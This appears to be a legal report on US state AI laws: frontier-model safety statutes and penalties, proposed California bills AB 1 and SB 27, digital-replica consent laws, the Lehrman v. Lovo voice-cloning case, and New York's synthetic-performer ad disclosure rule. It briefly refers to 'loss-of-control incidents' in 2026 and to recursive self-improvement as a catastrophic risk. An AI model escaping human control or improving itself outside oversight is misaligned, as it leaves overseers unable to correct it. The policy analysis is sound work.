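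The office can also write rules to implement the act. DWT notes that California did not give this broad power to the agency overseeing SB 53. The office could use it to specify how much detail a framework needs, which would make vague promises easier to challenge. A court would probably not let the office use its rules to restore the audit requirement that New York dropped.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Chip Dispatch reports that companies must register by January 1, 2027, and that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) is in charge. A spokesperson declined to say what action the state would take against companies that do not register.

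On the same day, Governor Hochul launched a research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. The centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It could provide some of the expertise an auditor would have brought. But the RAISE Act does not require companies to give outside testers access to their systems, so the centre will probably need companies' cooperation to examine unreleased ones.

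### How much a violation costs

Each state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty if a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or does not follow its own framework. In Illinois, the attorney general can also seek a penalty if the developer does not have the yearly audit. The maximum penalty depends on the severity of the violation in California, on whether it is the company's first violation in New York, and on both factors in Illinois.

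| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Highest maximum as a share of $500 million in revenue | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Fine for not filing a disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Who seeks the main penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
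| Who imposes the daily fine | No such fine | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |

Late amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the analysis for the California Legislature. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

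The maximum applies to each violation, so the total could be higher, but none of the statutes explains how to count violations. If a company repeats the same false safety claim in 12 documents and each document counts separately, the maximum is $12 million in California. In Illinois it could be $34 million ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 11). The company would argue that it made one false claim, or that a violation is "subsequent" only after a court has punished an earlier one.

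The daily fine for failing to register is even smaller. A company that ignored the Illinois or New York rule for a year would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid fees. The law forbids it to operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but the fine is small for a company of that size.

The penalties alone are unlikely to deter a rich company. If the attorney general sues, the lawsuit could harm the company more than the penalties, because the attorney general can obtain internal documents and customers may lose trust in the company's safety claims. Smaller frontier developers do not face the main penalty.

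### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 has become public, and the other two laws are not yet in force. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI.

It is unclear how much that case will test SB 53. Public descriptions of it emphasise deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, which older California laws also cover. The case does show that an attorney general has more to use against a developer than a $1 million penalty.

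### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that would go much further. Bonta, who enforces SB 53, sponsors both with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Work on the bills begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). Their terms may change considerably.

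AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a wider duty to report critical safety incidents, which would cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have to report an incident to the state within 24 hours, and alert an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

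To check a large frontier developer, AB 1 would have the state assign it an independent expert, called an embedded evaluator. Illinois lets the company choose its auditor and requires one audit a year. Under AB 1, the company could not choose a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator inside the company could notice a problem before a release. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also cover more companies and extend to the development of models.

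The computing threshold for coverage would fall to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on both bills. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. A well-funded startup with nothing on sale would then have the strongest duties, which do not apply to it under SB 53.

The bill would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Under the bill, these risks include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Cal OES could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 53 gives the state no comparable power.

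AB 1 would bring California closer to judging whether a company's precautions are adequate. Its supporters can point to the incidents of 2026, which SB 53 may not have required anyone to report. The main practical doubt is whether the state could find enough evaluators. They would need more access and technical skill than the Illinois auditors, and the trade groups already see a shortage of those auditors. Experts working inside a company for months might also grow too close to its staff. An emergency order based on a mistaken warning could shut down a service that many businesses rely on, and the harm would depend largely on how quickly the developer could appeal.

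### SB 27 and limits on computing

SB 27, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of AI development. Large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. Cal OES could then limit the computing a company spends on frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

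Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that Cal OES would adjust the caps every three months. Becker argues that the race to build more powerful systems is far outpacing the necessary safeguards. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, said on social media that full recursive self-improvement might begin in 2027. If he is right, enforcement that depends on injuries or yearly audits could come too late.

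Mowshowitz supports both bills but is much more cautious about SB 27. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the danger justifies that risk. He also reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes AB 1 but worries about SB 27's caps on the share of computing used for research.

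Capping the share of a laboratory's computing that can go to research would favour companies with large existing businesses. Under a 40% limit, a laboratory with 1,000 units of computing, most of which serve its customers, could use 400 for research. A laboratory with 300 units and few customers could use only 120, even if it had the better safety record. A company could also raise its research allowance by serving more customers.

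Mowshowitz expects some critics to object that both bills would protect the leading laboratories from competition. He answers that the meaningful restrictions would apply only to those laboratories and would disadvantage them. His answer is convincing for the leaders as a group, but a cap based on shares could still favour one leader over another.

Both bills could also conflict with a draft federal law that would block state rules on AI development for three years. Governor Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign them.

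## Consent for digital replicas of voices and likenesses

State laws on digital replicas depend mostly on consent. They let living people decide who may copy their voice or face, and let heirs decide after death. Some contracts that give away this control are unenforceable under these laws. In court, the main issue is usually whether the right person gave valid permission.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

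Tennessee's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) renamed the state's 1984 publicity law the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. The bill, which took effect on July 1, 2024, added voice to the name, photograph and likeness that the old law protected. Every individual, famous or not, has a property right in these attributes.

Under the act, a voice is a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's real voice or a simulation. A clone can therefore count as a singer's voice even if it contains none of her recordings. A person can be liable for any of these acts:

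- **Advertising and fundraising.** Somebody knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise, sell or raise money without consent.
- **Publication.** Somebody publishes, performs or transmits a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it.
- **Tools.** Somebody distributes software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that this is unauthorized.

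The publication rule doesn't require a sale or advertisement. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* points out that deepfakes could therefore trigger liability even without commercial use. For example, a student who posted a cruel recording in a classmate's cloned voice could be liable.

The tool rule clearly covers an app that only imitates one named singer, provided its distributor knows the singer has not agreed. It probably does not cover a general program that clones whatever voice the user uploads, because the program's main purpose is not to copy any particular person. A service that sells a catalogue of 500 cloned voices is harder to classify. The service as a whole has many uses, but a plaintiff could argue that each voice is a separate tool with only one use.

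Both artists and record labels can sue. A company qualifies if it has an exclusive contract for a person's services as a recording artist, or an exclusive license to distribute that person's recordings. This helps musicians who cannot afford a lawsuit, but a label could also sue over a fan's imitation that the artist would rather ignore. Film studios have no equivalent right to sue over copies of actors.

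Courts can award money and order violators to stop. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a violation is also a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail.

### Illinois's right of publicity

Illinois already barred people from using somebody's identity for commercial purposes without written consent. *Public Act 103-0836*, in force since January 1, 2025, also bars them from knowingly distributing a sound recording or audiovisual work that they actually know contains an unauthorized digital replica. As in Tennessee, this rule does not require a commercial purpose.

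The Illinois definition covers a new electronic copy of someone's voice, image or likeness that a reasonable person would take for an imitation of that person. It applies only to recordings and audiovisual works in which the person did not perform. A fake still photograph is therefore not a digital replica, although using one in an advertisement would break the older commercial rule. If someone adds a few cloned words to a real interview, the result might also fall outside the definition, because the person did appear in it.

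Illinois has no special rule for toolmakers, but a company may be liable if it materially helps someone distribute an unauthorized replica after it actually knows about the violation. For example, a cloning service would be at risk if it kept serving a customer after receiving proof that the customer was releasing fake songs. Companies that only store or transmit users' files can avoid liability by removing a replica quickly once they learn of it. Illinois borrowed this system from federal copyright law.

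The individual or anyone to whom they have transferred the right in writing can sue. Illinois also lets record labels sue on the same terms as Tennessee does. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and the violator's profits, or $1,000 if that is more.

### When a replica clause is unenforceable

A right to refuse is worth little to an actor who gave it up in the small print of an old contract. California's AB 2602, a 2024 bill by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, addresses this problem. It is now California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, and New York and Illinois have laws with nearly the same test. A clause on digital replicas is unenforceable if all of the following are true:

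1. The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It does not include a "reasonably specific description" of how the replica will be used.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

A clause is unenforceable only if every condition is met. A company can therefore keep its clause enforceable either by describing the uses or by dealing with a suitable lawyer or union representing the performer, and it doesn't need to do both.

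The laws apply to any agreement for personal or professional services, so they also protect people outside entertainment, such as a lecturer whose college wants to use a digital replica of her in online courses. They probably do not apply to somebody who sells a scan of their face but does no work for the buyer.

#### A clause that fails

Suppose a television studio hires an actor for one day to play a barista. She has no lawyer or union, and her contract includes this invented clause:

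> The Company may create a digital replica of the Performer and use it in any production, in any medium, forever.

The studio later uses her replica to give the barista new scenes in three more episodes. She would otherwise have performed these scenes in person, so the first condition is met. The words "any production" do not describe what the replica will do, and she had no qualified representative. The studio therefore cannot rely on the clause for the new scenes.

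The studio might still invoke an exception that keeps a vague clause enforceable for uses consistent with both the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. The exception would probably cover using the replica only to repair a mumbled word in the scene she filmed, but it is much less likely to cover three episodes of new acting. Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* also interprets the exception as keeping some broad descriptions of use enforceable, so parties could still dispute how far a new use may depart from the old performance.

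The rest of the contract stands. The actor keeps her fee, and the studio keeps the scene she filmed.

#### A clause that passes

The studio could instead have written:

> The Company may create a digital replica of the Performer's voice and use it to replace up to 20 lines of the Performer's dialogue in Episode 4. It may not use the replica for any other purpose.

This clause is enforceable even though the actor has no lawyer, because it specifies what the replica will say and where. The deal may still be bad for her, since the law does not require the studio to pay extra for the 20 lines.

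The first clause would also pass if a lawyer had negotiated her replica rights and she had signed a document that stated the commercial terms clearly and conspicuously. A talent agent who is not a lawyer would not be enough, and union membership would be enough only if the union's collective agreement expressly addressed replicas.

#### What follows when a clause fails

The contract laws remove the company's permission but set no fine or damages, so the performer needs another law, usually the right of publicity, to sue over the replica.

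The requirement that the replica replace in-person work leaves another gap. Suppose a company uses an actor's cloned voice to record 100,000 birthday greetings, each with a different customer's name. The company could argue that no actor would have recorded so many, so the replica did not replace her work. She could answer that she would have recorded some of them, or a single general greeting.

#### Differences between the contract laws

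California's law applies to new performances recorded on or after January 1, 2025, regardless of the contract's date. A broad clause in a 1995 contract could therefore be unenforceable for a replica performance made today.

Illinois covers fewer contracts. *Public Act 103-0830*, the original Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, applies only to agreements made after August 9, 2024. It made the whole replica clause unenforceable and had no exception for uses consistent with the original work. *Public Act 104-0282* added that exception and limited the rule to new performances recorded from January 1, 2026. In *Edly-Allen advances measure to protect artists from AI* (Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus, 2025), Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz said the change would match other states' standards and help create a national standard.

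New York's law took effect in January 2025, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. Under the text in New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas*, a contract clause that does not meet the law's requirements is "void and unenforceable" as it relates to a new performance by a digital replica.

New York also has the most demanding definition of a digital replica in a contract. According to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law*, a copy qualifies only if a layperson could not readily distinguish it from the real voice or likeness. California requires a highly realistic copy that is readily identifiable as the person. A recognizable voice clone with a slight robotic tone might therefore qualify in California but not in New York.

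Fashion models in New York have stronger protection under the state's Fashion Workers Act, which requires their clear written consent to a replica, separate from any agreement with an agency (Hilfer, 2026, *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*). The consent must state the scope, purpose, pay and duration, and hiring a lawyer does not remove this requirement. A model can sue or complain to the state's labor department, and may receive extra damages of up to 300% of the actual loss.

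### Control after death

States must decide who can consent for a dead performer and for how long. New York rewrote its rules on December 11, 2025, with immediate effect. The state requires consent from the heirs, executors or others who hold the right, which lasts for 40 years after death.

New York's law protects only people who were domiciled (had their permanent home) in the state when they died. According to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026), the person's name, voice or likeness must also have had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. The family of an unknown accountant would therefore usually have no claim. The special rule on replicas in films and recordings applies to performers, defined as people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living.

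DWT's *New York State of Mind* explains that before the amendment, a studio could use a replica of a dead actor in a fictional role if the credits stated conspicuously that the actor had not authorized it. The amendment removed this option, so a studio now needs consent to cast a replica of a dead New York actor as a detective in a new film. It can still use a replica without consent to portray the actor in a film about the actor's life.

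The amendment also changed the definition of a replica. According to *New York legislation requires disclosure on AI-generated performers in advertising* (Savare, Sterba and Tijani, 2026), the old definition required a copy so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the person had performed. A producer could argue that nobody would believe this if the film was openly advertised as using AI. The new definition requires only a highly realistic copy that is readily identifiable as the person, so disclosing the use of AI no longer supports that argument in the same way. It also covers real performances that have been materially altered.

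Distributors also have less protection. Once notified that a replica is unauthorized, they must remove the work as soon as is "technically and practically feasible". Hilfer reports that the rights holder can recover the greater of $2,000 or actual damages, plus any further profits and punitive damages.

California's AB 1836 created a similar right in 2024. The people who hold a dead personality's rights must consent before anyone uses a digital replica of that person in a film, program or sound recording. The right lasts for 70 years after death, and the minimum award for an unauthorized replica is $10,000. According to Cozen O'Connor's *New California AI Laws Protect Against Unauthorized Use of AI Replicas*, AB 1836 and AB 2602 share a definition of digital replica.

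For 50 years after a person's death, Illinois requires written consent for commercial uses of their voice or likeness. Its separate ban on knowingly distributing unauthorized replicas also covers dead people but states no time limit, so it is unclear how long that protection lasts.

Tennessee's right over a person's voice and likeness can last indefinitely. It continues for 10 years after death and then ends only if somebody proves that the person's identity has gone unused commercially for two years. Under the ELVIS Act, selling a recording in which the person's voice is readily identifiable counts as commercial use. A singer's estate can therefore keep the right for as long as the singer's albums stay on sale, but may lose it 12 years after the death if there is no commercial use.

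| Point | Tennessee | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of a living person's voice that need consent | Advertising, fundraising and knowing publication of any kind | Commercial use and knowing distribution of a replica | Advertising and trade | Advertising and merchandise |
| Liability for toolmakers | Yes, if the tool mainly copies a particular person | Only for knowingly helping a violation | No special rule | No special rule |
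| Record labels can sue | Yes | Yes | No special rule | No special rule |
| Duration after death | 10 years, then while commercial use continues | 50 years for commercial use | 40 years | 70 years |
| Minimum award for a replica | None | $1,000 | $2,000 if the person is dead | $10,000 if the person is dead |
| Limit on replica clauses in contracts | None in the ELVIS Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### News, satire and documentary

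All four states allow some replicas without consent. A news program can show a fake recording of a mayor to report on it, and a comedian can use a cloned voice to mock a film star. The exemptions differ most for works that present a replica as real.

Tennessee exempts an audiovisual work that portrays somebody as themselves, unless the work is intended to create, and does create, the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. Illinois similarly limits its exemption for documentaries and biographical films. A producer whose documentary uses a cloned voice to read a living senator's published letters would be wise to tell the audience in both states that the voice is a replica.

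Illinois also exempts "any political campaign" from its ban on distributing replicas. A candidate could release a recording that clones an opponent's voice without breaking this act, although laws on election deepfakes might still apply. Tennessee has no such exemption.

New York's exemptions for replicas of dead performers include satire, criticism, newsworthy works, documentaries and brief incidental uses. They also cover portraying performers as themselves in a partly fictional work, but not in a live musical performance. A concert by a dead singer's replica therefore needs consent, even if it tells the story of the singer's life.

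Savare and colleagues give a broader list of exemptions, which includes fictional films in general. Those exemptions probably apply to ordinary uses, such as a living actor playing a dead star. DWT's narrower list concerns digital replicas and is consistent with the legislature's decision to require consent for new fictional roles.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

New York's new legislation on replicas of living people covers only contracts. The state's older Civil Rights Law bars using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and *Lehrman v. Lovo* tested whether this ban covers an AI clone.

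Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who sold recordings to anonymous buyers on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. Oetken (2025), the federal judge in their case, set out their allegations in *Opinion and Order*. A judge must assume such allegations are true when a defendant asks for an early dismissal. Sage received $400 in 2019 for what the buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 in 2020 after the buyer promised to use his recordings for "research purposes only". Both buyers were working for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voice-overs.

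In 2023 the actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded identical to Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo confirmed that it had made these voices from the Fiverr recordings but called its use "fully permissioned". The actors sued in May 2024 on behalf of themselves and other voice actors.

Oetken allowed part of the case to continue in July 2025:

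| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A recognizable clone can count as a person's voice |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo allegedly promised customers rights it could not give |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used part of it to promote its product |
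| Copyright in recordings used for training | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright in the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording but not a voice |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors did not show that their voices identified the source of a product |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The alleged lies were promises already covered by the contract claim |

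Lovo mainly argued that because New York had expressly protected dead people from digital replicas, the Civil Rights Law must not protect living people from them. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had ruled in 2018 that a computer-generated figure in a video game could count as a person's portrait, so legislators did not need to add protection for the living. He saw no reason to treat a voice more narrowly than a picture. He also held that giving the clones invented names did not defeat the claim.

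The law's one-year deadline for suing was another obstacle, since Lovo had begun using the voices years earlier. Republishing material can restart the deadline, and Oetken thought this might apply because Lovo's software kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices. If other courts agree, a company that keeps a cloned voice on sale could face claims long after it made the clone.

The consumer claim also matters to Lovo's customers. Lovo promised them full commercial rights, but Oetken wrote that they could be liable under New York law. A business that buys a cloned voice for an advertisement therefore cannot safely rely on the seller's assurance of permission.

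The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the claim about training, according to the docket entries collected in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *lerhman v lovo*. The court never decided that request. Lovo notified the court that it had filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on May 27, 2026 (*Notice of Bankruptcy*, 2026). In Chapter 7, a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halted lawsuits against Lovo, and Oetken paused the case the next day.

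Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. Even if the actors won, there might be little money to share among everyone whose voice the company cloned. The 2025 ruling remains useful to other plaintiffs but does not bind other judges. No court has decided whether the actors' allegations are true.

Larger companies now face similar suits. In August 2026 Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss cases by book narrators and others over the use of their voices in developing AI (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (Houghton, 2026) describes a class action by the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery that accuses the AI music company Suno of exploiting artists' identities. In October a California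 judge rejected Google's request to dismiss a suit by David Greene, a former NPR host, over a voice in its NotebookLM product (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). These defendants could pay a large award, so the cases may settle questions that Lovo's bankruptcy left open.

### The performers' case

The performers' argument is partly about pay. If their allegations are true, Lehrman and Sage received $1,600 between them for recordings that let Lovo sell unlimited synthetic speech in their voices, in competition with them. A consent rule lets a performer refuse such a deal or set a price that reflects the work the replica will replace.

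Consent also concerns control over what a person appears to say. One of Lovo's founders said customers could make a cloned voice say anything, even something its owner had never said. A voice actor who refuses to work on political advertisements could hear her own voice in one, and listeners would have no reason to doubt that she had agreed. Later payment would not fully repair the harm to her reputation.

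Consent laws can help protect actors' pay only when a company copies a particular person. A company can avoid these laws by using a synthetic voice or performer that resembles no real person, which may take just as much work from actors.

### Objections about speech

Critics worry that laws written against AI clones will also cover ordinary imitation. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* warns that Tennessee's definition of voice may apply to human imitators, including cover bands, because it includes any simulation that listeners can identify. A band that posted a convincing tribute recording would know that the original singer had not authorized it, and the publication rule applies even without a commercial purpose.

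The band could reply that listeners attribute the sound to the band, not the famous singer. It could also rely on the act's fair-use exemptions. But these apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", so a satirist or musician whose work fits an exemption's description may still have to argue a constitutional case. A careful publisher may drop a lawful parody to avoid the legal expense.

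A legislature can reduce this problem and still protect people against clones, as Illinois has done. The Illinois replica rule applies only to copies made with a computer or other technology, and its exemption for satire does not depend on a constitutional ruling. Tennessee could adopt the same wording and still cover the AI recordings that prompted its law. With clearer wording, fewer cases would depend on how courts apply constitutional tests.

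### Objections about signing away a likeness

One objection to the contract laws is that adults should be free to sell their likeness on any terms they choose. An unrepresented actor might gladly accept $50,000 for unlimited use of a replica, but a studio that cannot rely on those terms may refuse to pay that much. The actor could solve the problem by hiring a lawyer, though the cost could be hard to justify for a smaller fee.

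The best reply is that the laws prohibit very little. An actor can still license a replica without a lawyer if the contract describes the uses, and a studio that knows what it wants can easily write that description. If the studio can't describe the uses, neither side can estimate what the license is worth, and the studio is usually better able to bear that uncertainty than an actor hired by the day.

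The opposite objection is that the laws protect performers too little, because a represented performer can still sign away the rights to a replica forever. The statutes do not require the lawyer to obtain a good price or a time limit. A 20-year-old with a bad lawyer could grant rights that still bind her at 60, when her replica can be used in ways nobody imagined when she signed.

Representation gives the performer a chance to understand and bargain over the clause, and a union can set minimum terms that no actor could win alone. But representation does not solve the problem of very long agreements. A legislature could address this by requiring consent to expire after a fixed number of years, or by applying New York's rule for models to all performers, so that every replica license had to state its purpose, pay and duration.

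## Disclosure of synthetic performers in advertising

Consent laws do not cover people a company invents for an ad, so New York requires a label instead. Section 396-b of the state's General Business Law, which Governor Hochul signed on December 11, 2025, requires certain advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an ad contains a synthetic performer. It took effect on June 9, 2026. The law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) stresses that the duty depends on what the ad contains, not on whether it misleads anyone.

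### Who has the duty

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) places the disclosure duty on anyone who deals in goods, property or services as a business and who "produces or creates" a commercial advertisement for them. This includes a shoe company that generates its own ads, but not someone selling an old sofa online, who is not in the business of selling sofas. A candidate for office sells neither property nor a service, so campaign ads fall under other laws.

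The wording makes it unclear who must disclose when the shoe company hires an agency. The agency could argue that it deals in advertising rather than shoes, and the company could argue that it didn't create the ad. An older part of the same section covers anyone who "causes, directly or indirectly" an ad to be made, but the new rule omits those words. If a court accepted both arguments, nobody would have to disclose, so it would probably treat commissioning an ad as producing it. Croke Fairchild and Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025) also place the main responsibility on the brand.

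Section 396-b does not define "advertisement", but the rule applies "in any medium or media". A television spot, a poster and a sponsored post on social media are advertisements in the ordinary sense. A photograph of an AI-generated model in an online shop's product listing is less clearly an advertisement, and Croke Fairchild advises companies to check their listings as well as their campaigns.

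Lawyers disagree about whether New York's disclosure law covers ads made elsewhere. Neumann writes in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (2026) that the duty applies whenever an ad reaches New York consumers, wherever the company is based. Croke Fairchild considers the question open, because the older rule covers ads placed before the public "in this state" and the new one omits that phrase. A New York court would have little reason to exempt a national campaign that ran on New York televisions. Fining a Texas restaurant because one New Yorker saw its local ad online would be harder to justify.

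### What makes a performer synthetic

A digital figure is a synthetic performer if it meets every part of the definition:

- It is a digital asset that somebody created, reproduced or modified by computer.
- They used generative AI or "a software algorithm".
- They intended it to give the impression of an audiovisual or visual performance.
- The performance appears to be that of a human performer.
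- Viewers could not recognise that performer as any identifiable natural performer.

AI-generated scenery, products and slogans therefore need no label. But the words "software algorithm" extend the law well beyond generative AI. Neumann notes that they could cover traditional computer animation and motion capture, which film studios used long before image generators existed. Motion capture adds a complication because the digital figure copies a real actor's movements and may still be recognisable as that actor.

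The definition does not specify how much of a person must appear. A generated hand that models a watch might count as a human performance, and so might 200 generated spectators behind a car. Croke Fairchild treats both cases as unresolved and describes labelling them as a cautious choice, not a legal requirement. The argument for treating the hand as a performer is stronger, because it does work that a hand model would otherwise do.

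### Actual knowledge

The disclosure duty applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" that the ad contains a synthetic performer. If an agency sends a shoe company a synthetic image of a runner, and everyone at the company assumes she is a real model, the company has no duty to disclose that she is synthetic, even if a more careful client would have asked.

A large company's knowledge is harder to establish. The first version of the bill also counted the knowledge of the company's "agent or employee", but legislators removed those words. If a junior designer at the shoe company knew that the runner was generated but the marketing director did not, a court would have to decide whether the designer's knowledge counts as the company's. General legal rules often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but the company would argue that the legislature considered and rejected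 that result here.

Suppose instead that a customer points out that the runner has six fingers, and the company then confirms that she is not real. The company now has actual knowledge, but it did not when it "produced" the ad. The safest course is to label or withdraw the ad, because running it without a label would mean relying on a narrow argument about timing.

The knowledge requirement also gives companies a reason not to ask whether an ad contains a synthetic performer. Croke Fairchild observes that careful records of how an ad was made can give a company the knowledge that triggers the duty to disclose. The firm still recommends keeping them, partly because a company needs the same records to prove that an exemption applies.

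### A conspicuous label

New York requires the disclosure to be in the advertisement itself, so a notice on the company's website would not be enough. The law does not define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording, type size or position. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* concludes that, at a minimum, people must be able to see and understand the label, which rules out fine print and a caption that flashes by.

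Croke Fairchild suggests borrowing the standard of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Under that standard, a label should be close to the figure it describes, and its size, contrast and time on screen should be enough for viewers to notice it. Showing "AI-generated performer" beside the runner for all of a 15-second video would be a strong disclosure, while showing the same words in pale grey for the last half-second would be a weak one. "Made with AI" is a riskier label because a viewer could take it to mean that AI had edited the background.

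### Exemptions and the position of publishers

Audio advertisements are exempt, so a radio ad can use a synthetic voice without a label. The advertising lawyer Samantha Rothaus objects that "voice-over performers are performers too", according to Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*, which draws on a Bloomberg Law report. The rule is less clear for a video ad that has a synthetic voice-over but shows no one on screen, such as one with only footage of a car. It is not an audio ad, but the definition of a synthetic performer requires an audiovisual or visual performance. Croke Fairchild advises advertisers not to assume that the exemption covers such ads.

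The law also exempts ads in which the use of AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer", such as dubbing a real actor's speech into Spanish. If the advertiser also uses AI to reshape the actor's mouth to fit the Spanish words, the exemption may not apply, because the AI has changed the picture as well as the language. The ad may still need no label, because viewers can recognise the actor and she therefore doesn't meet the definition of a synthetic performer.

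Promotion of films, television programmes, video games and other expressive works is exempt if the synthetic performer's use in the ad is consistent with its use in the work. For example, a trailer can show a film's AI-generated detective as it appears in the film without a label. A coffee ad featuring the same detective would need a label, because coffee is not an expressive work.

Newspapers, television stations, streaming services, billboard owners and other media that only carry an ad have no duty under section 396-b. An early version of the bill exempted them only if they acted within five days of a written notice, but the final version has no such condition. Croke Fairchild warns that some published summaries still describe the five-day rule. A television station that makes an ad for its own subscription service is an advertiser, so the exemption does not cover it. The law also does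 not change section 230, the federal rule that shields online services from most liability for content that others provide.

### Four test cases

**An invented spokesperson.** A skin-cream company generates a woman who smiles and says that the cream cured her acne. She meets every part of the definition, so the company must label her. It would have to do so even if she were famous. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whom a company launched in 2025, has a large following but is not a natural performer. Even with the label, the ad would have a more serious problem, because an FTC rule bans fabricated customer testimonials. Croke Fairchild points out that disclosing that the customer is synthetic does not fix a fake endorsement.

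**A cloned celebrity.** The company instead uses AI to make a film star praise the cream. Viewers recognise the star, so the figure fails the last part of the definition and needs no label under section 396-b. The legislature left recognisable people to the consent laws, which the section expressly preserves. This makes sense if the star never agreed, because a label would not remedy the lack of consent. It makes less sense if she agreed, because the company can then show her praising a cream she has never tried, in a performance she never gave, and section 396-b does not require it to tell viewers.

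The exclusion refers to an identifiable natural "performer", while California's version refers to a "person". If the company cloned a local dentist who had never acted, it could therefore need his consent and, on a literal reading, a label too. A court might avoid that result by counting anyone shown performing in an ad as a performer.

If an editor uses AI to remove a spot from a real actor's chin or correct the light, the actor is still recognisable and so is not a synthetic performer. If the editor changes his face until nobody could identify him, the result is a synthetic performer. Loeb & Loeb's *NY Enacts First-of-Its-Kind AI Disclosure Law* reads the law more broadly, as covering an ad that makes a performer say things he never said or substantially alters his expressions. That reading would serve the law's purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the text if viewers can still tell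 who he is.

The statute does not specify who must be able to recognise the performer, which matters because most actors in advertisements are not famous. If recognition by the actor's friends and agent is enough, the law covers almost no lightly edited actors. If ordinary viewers must recognise the actor, an advertisement with a retouched unknown could need a label, while one with an equally retouched star would not.

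A cartoon character, such as a talking tiger in a cereal advertisement, does not give the impression of a human performance, so it falls outside the definition even though the statute has no exemption for cartoons. A digital woman with slightly enlarged eyes and smooth skin is a closer case. The definition depends on the impression her makers intended and does not include the word "realistic", so she probably needs a label if they meant viewers to take her for a person.

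### Fines for 40 undisclosed ads

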